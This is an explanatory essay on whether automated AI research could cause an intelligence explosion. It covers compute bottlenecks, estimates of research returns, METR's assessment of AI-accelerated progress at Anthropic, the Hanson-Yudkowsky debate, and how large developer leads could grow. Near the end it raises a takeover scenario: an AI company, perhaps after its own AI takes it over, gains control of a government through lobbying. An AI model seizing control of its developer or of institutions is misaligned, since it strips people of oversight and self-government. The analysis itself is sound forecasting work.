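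Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour can replace chips without limit if σ is above 1, but chips become a bottleneck if it is below 1. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If the two inputs replace each other easily, a company should switch strongly to whichever becomes relatively cheaper.

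When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, so there was no bottleneck. But researchers may need to test an idea at nearly full size to know whether it will work in a frontier model, and full-size models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many near-frontier experiments each company could afford. Chips became much cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

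Neither result is strong, since both rest on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no record of most companies' research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year. This in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments, which the second version is supposed to study. The one-third figure may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so much.

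The disagreement is partly about how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. AI that got better at extrapolating would reduce the bottleneck without new chips. But some improvements hardly show up at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little.

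Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could find out more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

### What past progress suggests about r

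Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for doing this and tried them on cases that included software. Eth and Davidson's paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compared how quickly software had improved with how quickly research inputs had grown, and argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson then wrote Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* with Tom Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made further estimates in 2025, counting the authors of published papers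 as the research input. The newest figure comes from Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who also collected most of the others:

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
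| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also aren't independent, because both Forethought papers draw heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

The estimates also share a more serious weakness, which is that research effort and the number of chips rose together over the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on their having more chips. Chan and colleagues think this would make r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates could also be too low. Most ignore improvements made after pretraining, and if one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, counting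 copies understates what smarter AI would add.

Davidson and Houlden combined their estimates with guesses about the initial jump and the distance to the limits of software. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures are useful as a summary of what two well-informed people believe, but all the uncertainty about r applies to them too.

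### The work left over for people

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly while people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, research goes only ten times as fast. How quickly the human share shrinks may matter as much as r.

Tadepalli builds this into the model by splitting A into efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI can already handle, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can handle at all. The simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as this implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

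An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks. As with r, the return on each has to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from how quickly the computing needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, combined with three estimates from training. By this estimate, efficiency grows at 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, multiplying by about 2.5 each year. Staff at frontier companies grew at 0.86 on the same scale, so the return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

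Estimating the return on capability takes more guesswork because nobody has a list of every AI research task. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Based on how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that only people could still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that earlier research attributed to better software, and gets a return on capability of 3.45.

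When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli cautions that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help most.

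The high figure for capability is more doubtful than the low one for efficiency, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer or an expert can check. If the last tasks left to people are ones like deciding which research direction is worth two years of work, a longer horizon on METR's tasks may do little to automate them.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in ability has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From past data, they take the return on research to be about 1, and estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises their measure of capability by 6.5%. On these estimates, a one-point gain on the index has to make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15) for the loop to sustain itself.

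Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point, so the loop would not be sustaining itself yet. They base this on Anthropic engineers' self-reported fourfold speed-up, spread over 16 points of progress, and think those reports are very likely exaggerated. If the speed-up was only twofold, the gain is about 4% a point. But they also suspect that the gain is rising, and an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop is uncertain too. It would fall to about 8% if the return on research were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, and a 9% gain would then be enough.

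Even a self-sustaining loop could be temporary or narrow. For example, AI might speed up the low-level code that runs on chips, but code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. AI would then have to find gains elsewhere. AI might also become far better at the parts of AI research that computers can score, without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to such skills is more likely in the near term than a general one. A narrow acceleration might bring large advances in mathematics and software but little improvement at getting a bill through parliament. It would be the foom that Shapira has in mind only if the gains spread.

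### Thorstad's case against a singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require a long period of accelerating growth, which is so unusual that anyone predicting it needs very good evidence. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and that physical resources are limited. Huge increases in computing power, he adds, have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

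The growth model already includes the first of these points, diminishing returns, as β. Diminishing returns can be severe while r is still well above 1, so they don't by themselves rule out accelerating progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, effort doubled about four times while density doubled about 20 times, so r was around 5. Bloom's measure of effort was based on spending, so it included equipment, and Chan and colleagues note that r would be lower for researchers alone. Still, if better chips had supplied the extra researchers and equipment by themselves, progress would have accelerated.

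Whether improvements look modest depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, but the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. This considerably weakens Thorstad's point about modest improvements, but it also makes the other side's phrase "a thousand times as intelligent" hard to interpret.

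Thorstad's argument about slow steps is much harder to answer. The most obvious slow step is the supply of chips for experiments, and the best attempt to measure it produced two opposite results. The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence that AI will or won't get past this step.

Thorstad makes a good case against taking unlimited growth for granted, but a weaker one against a smaller burst of progress, which could also be dangerous. Forethought gives a 60% chance of three years of progress in one, which is far less than a singularity. An explosion that stopped after a year could still leave regulators, rival companies and safety researchers several years behind.

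### Chip design and chip factories

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. AI can write better software, design better chips, or help build more chips by automating the factories and the industries that supply them.

The software loop is the fastest. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, although training a new model takes months. Chip design is slower because a better design is useless until a factory has made the chips in quantity and someone has installed them in a data centre, which usually takes a year or more. A new factory takes several years to build, and new manufacturing technology can take much longer. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's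 chips, would take decades.

Very capable AI could shorten these times, but less easily than it could shorten a training run, because concrete has to set and machines have to be delivered. If software progress stalls for lack of chips, the hardware loops can restart it by supplying more. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that a hardware-driven explosion would remain possible even if a software explosion stalled or never happened. It might begin more gradually but eventually become very fast. The gains from a software explosion would probably stay within one company or country, while those from the full chain of production would be spread more widely.

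Money connects the loops, because more capable AI earns more and its developers spend the income on chips and data for the next generation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in several sectors together with this economic feedback. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assumed full automation of software research and automation of just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. This is the same artefact as before, but the simulation suggests that modest automation outside software could add a lot to the feedback. The build-up also takes years, rather than the days or months of a foom, and the factories, power stations and data centres would be visible during that time.

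## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

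Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

### A steeper line

The published part of the case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

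The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which according to Brinsa covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make 1.4 the misleading figure.

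One unusually good model could also make the line look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump in Anthropic's scores, with Claude Mythos, followed by a rise at the old pace. The unreleased models are evidence against this, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well.

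The difference between a one-time jump and a lasting speedup matters more as time passes. If a company gains six months of progress in one jump and then returns to its old pace, it will have made 30 months of progress after two years, compared with 48 months for a company whose pace doubled.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That share is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

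If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also uses this figure.

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

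Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

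Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI doing the research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

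In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts, but the announcement therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

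### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers mostly improve the efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all of the extra progress:

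software speed-up = (P − c) / (1 − c)

P is the speed-up in overall progress, and c is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute. If P is 2, software has to improve three times as fast as before when c is a half, and 2.5 times as fast when c is a third. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

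Finding better software takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, doubling the pace of research progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up the easy ones faster than before for several months, so maintaining the new pace now takes more effort than reaching it did. She therefore estimates a labour speed-up of roughly ten times, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

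She uses "tenfold" to mean that researchers do ten days' work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less.

Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this fits her estimate well, but METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The answer depends heavily on P. If we start from METR's lower figure of 1.4 and keep the other steps the same, the labour speed-up is only about 2.6 to 3.2, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. AI might also help researchers choose better experiments or run them more cheaply, in which case a smaller labour speed-up would be enough.

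The equal weights on labour and experiments are also assumed for convenience, not measured. If chips were a severe bottleneck, with ρ at −1 in the production function from the previous section, no amount of labour could more than double research effort, so labour alone could not produce a 2.5-fold software speed-up. Either the bottleneck is weaker than that, or something besides AI labour caused much of the acceleration.

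### Eight times the code

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied a research speedup much smaller than eightfold.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and uses the same kind of square-root formula to combine code with their other work. If the other work doesn't speed up, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

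The result changes surprisingly little if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they were needed in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes, researchers would have a use for only twice as much code even if coding took no time, because they could only double the hours they spent on everything else. The eightfold rise in code rules this out, unless researchers were writing code they had no use for. At the other extreme, where code can replace nearly all other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and the extra hours would account for almost half of the eightfold rise.

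The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for their tasks, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times, which lowers the estimated speed-up to about 2.1. Researchers also now write code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, commenting on Kwa's draft, suggested that after allowing for wordiness and low-value code, there might be only 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's basic formula, that gives a speed-up of about 1.6.

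Kwa settles on about 2.5, but stresses that others at METR disagree. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to 2.5 gives overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, which is close to METR's estimate with all developers included and far from a doubling. Kwa's and Cotra's figures aren't directly comparable, because Kwa's data ended in June and counted only the effect of coding agents, while Cotra was estimating the total effect in the autumn. Still, a rise from 2.5 to ten within a few months would be very fast, so I think Kwa's figure is a reason to doubt the high end of Cotra's range.

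### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The time to superintelligence depends heavily on whether the speedup compounds. Suppose, hypothetically, that superintelligence is six years away at the old pace of research. At a steady doubled pace, it would take three years. If the pace starts at double and keeps doubling every six months, it would take about 14 months.

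Lifland and colleagues, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, also moved their forecasts earlier and now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Under one of their methods, this happens by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent pace.

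Their methods mostly agree, but several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those would affect many of the forecasts at once. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and the group hasn't settled on an explanation. This is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, though it gives little reason to trust the new dates to within a few months.

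Cotra's extrapolation would fail if new ideas got harder to find faster than AI could add research effort, or if researchers ran short of chips for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The extrapolation could also fail because the measured gains are mostly on well-specified tasks, and an AI that runs experiments quickly may still be poor at deciding which ones to run.

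### Different companies, different lines

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

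These figures measure how much work AI can take over, not how fast OpenAI's models improve. A researcher whose whole job consisted of such tasks would be about 1.9 times as fast if the agents finished 46% of them instantly but gave no help with the rest. The speedup would be larger if the agents partly helped with the other tasks, and smaller if the researcher spent time checking their work.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, The News International reported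 an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The remark is weaker evidence than the index, but the two don't have to conflict. Ideas get harder to find, so a company needs more and more research effort to keep progressing at a steady pace. AI could be supplying a large part of that effort without progress accelerating.

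In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared METR's assessment with public data from Epoch AI's index and found a different pattern. The industry's best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models drove the 2024 change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

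Anthropic could double its pace while the industry's pace stayed constant, because a company that is catching up with the leader can speed up a lot without raising the top score much. Epoch's index also leaves out unreleased models, which METR could include.

OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year late. METR agrees that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so, so outsiders can't check the judgement on which the two explanations differ.

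### Which theories fit

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Forethought's Tom Davidson says he became much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating even if the stock of chips stays fixed.

According to Davidson, a moderate gain in AI capability recently produced a large gain in research labour, so that part of the feedback loop looks much stronger than he had thought. He adds that the extra labour seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of chips. He concludes that this rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but that follows only if METR is right that AI labour was the main cause of the speedup.

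A later bottleneck is still quite possible. In the previous section's example with ρ at −0.2, extra labour could raise research effort as much as 32-fold before chips stopped it, so researchers could learn little from a doubling about where the limit was. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may work only in larger models. If so, software progress would slow once training compute stopped growing, which hasn't happened yet.

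Cunningham and colleagues' test of whether the loop sustains itself is also inconclusive. It requires each index point to raise research productivity by about 15%, or by about 8% if returns to research are higher. METR's steeper line for Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year. If Cotra's tenfold speed-up built up entirely over the past year, that is about 8% per point, roughly equal to the lower threshold and well below the higher one. Anthropic's index may also differ from the one Cunningham and colleagues used.

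More data from Anthropic would help show what caused its acceleration. If the cause was reasoning training, its models' scores should keep rising at roughly the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up AI research in the way Cotra's extrapolation requires, the scores should rise faster with each new generation of models, including those Anthropic hasn't released.

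## Would one system end up in control, or several?

Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it might help other developers go faster. One company may pull far ahead if companies can keep such methods secret, but several will speed up together if the methods get out. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which outcome to expect in a series of blog posts in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again in person in 2011, and the posts came out as a book in 2013.

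### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else. He thought it could then quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. One precedent he cited was the origin of life, when a molecule that could copy itself appeared and its descendants took over the planet.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies over decades or longer, building on one another's inventions.

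The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky begins with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to keep improving its own tools in private until it can take over the world. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe the plan, and was sceptical because toolmakers usually do better by selling their tools and buying most of what they need from others. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse in the 1960s, along with other tools meant partly to speed up the team's own work. The tools changed computing, but mostly through other companies. Today's AI companies sell access to their models but also use unreleased ones in their own research.

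Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson favored deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced today's models. Yudkowsky thought a human-level mind could run on a home computer of the time with the right algorithm. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Deep learning succeeded as a simple, general way of learning, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, but it needed enormous computing power, and he had played down that need.

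*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the predictions in the debate and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Several commenters judged important points in Yudkowsky's favor, partly because the debate's 700 pages contain few clear predictions.

The need for computing power makes a small, unknown project less likely to overtake everyone else. But it also limits the competition to the few companies that can afford the chips, whereas Hanson imagined an economy of many inventors. He also expected progress to come from many small improvements, which are harder for one project to monopolise than a few big insights. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that a much simpler system would probably match GPT-4 within a few years, using at most two new ideas.

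The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought different systems would store knowledge in incompatible ways. Researchers can combine some neural networks by averaging their weights, but this generally works only for networks that share their early training. A cruder method, training one model on another's answers, works for almost any pair of language models. Knowledge therefore passes between rival projects more easily than Yudkowsky expected, whether or not the leading project agrees to share it.

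Shapira later debated Hanson and says in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that he wanted to produce the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 exchange.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might not use it. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs at first and might have failed. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably leave one project in front, while one lasting years would probably involve several.

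A short formula shows why speed matters so much:

leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival, and capability means the amount of research a system can do on a given set of chips. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 (2^6) times as capable, and on the same chips it does as much research in a week as its rival does in about 15 months.

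But a lead measured in months may not stay the same length when progress speeds up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) at first assumed that it could. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years to about four months would give the same advantage as those 30 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so he gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

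The military comparison slightly overstates the advantage of a technological lead. An army sent back 30 years would soon run out of the fuel and spare parts that only the economy of its own time could supply. An AI company whose lead is only in software has a similar problem, since it still needs other people's factories and power stations.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo himself identified a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader knows 60 useful ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival finds ten a month, the rival is six months behind. If everyone's research then becomes 12 times as fast, the rival finds 120 a month, and the same 60 ideas give the leader a lead of only two weeks. With capability now doubling every month instead of every year, a two-week lead makes the leader about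 1.4 times as capable as its rival, the same ratio as before the speed-up.

The lead stays at six months only if each project relies on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research, which every project can use, is like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides most of the push, the gap in seconds shrinks.

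So the leader's advantage could be from 1.4 to 64 in this example, depending on how much of its progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He also pointed out that such a company, perhaps after being taken over by its own AI, could gain control of a government through lobbying and political campaigns, without having to defeat it in a war.

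### How rivals catch up

The quickest way to catch up is to steal the leader's weights. If a rival that is six months behind steals a model that is three months behind the leader's best, its disadvantage in the monthly-doubling case falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of eight. Stolen weights are also easier to use than most stolen technology, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make its first bomb, partly because it had to build the industry to produce the nuclear material.

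Employees who change companies can't legally take the weights, but they do take ideas and knowledge of which experiments failed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list ways Chinese developers benefit from American work, including espionage, returning staff, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers.

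They give most attention to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. However, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think distillation is the only reason the gap has narrowed, and that Chinese developers have also become more efficient.

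These leaks may not speed up as much as AI research does. Kokotajlo expected only slightly more spying and leaking in a fast takeoff, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. If a serious leak happens once a year on average, a three-month takeoff has about a 78% chance of finishing before the first one, while a five-year takeoff has less than a 1% chance.

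A leading developer can also stop rivals from distilling its best model by not releasing it. It would lose income, which was Hanson's objection to UberTool, but a company with rich investors could probably afford that for a year or two. The gaps between developers during a takeoff may therefore differ from today's, because the leader would have more reason to keep its best model to itself.

### How far apart developers are now

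The leading American AI companies have released models of similar ability. In spring 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the margins of error on their scores overlapped. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average eight points behind the best closed ones, a gap that Epoch AI estimated at four months. At that rate, about two months separated the four American companies. By the autumn, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI led the index. But a company could have a much better model that it hasn't released.

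The size of the open-weight gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in August. The best open models have mostly been Chinese, so these figures also roughly measure the gap between China and the United States.

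Anthropic estimated in *2028* (2026) that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but other reports suggest that they could widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, usually releases major models six months apart. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

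China has more companies near the front of AI development. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer falls behind, another can take its place, so China's position depends less on any one company.

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the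 world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

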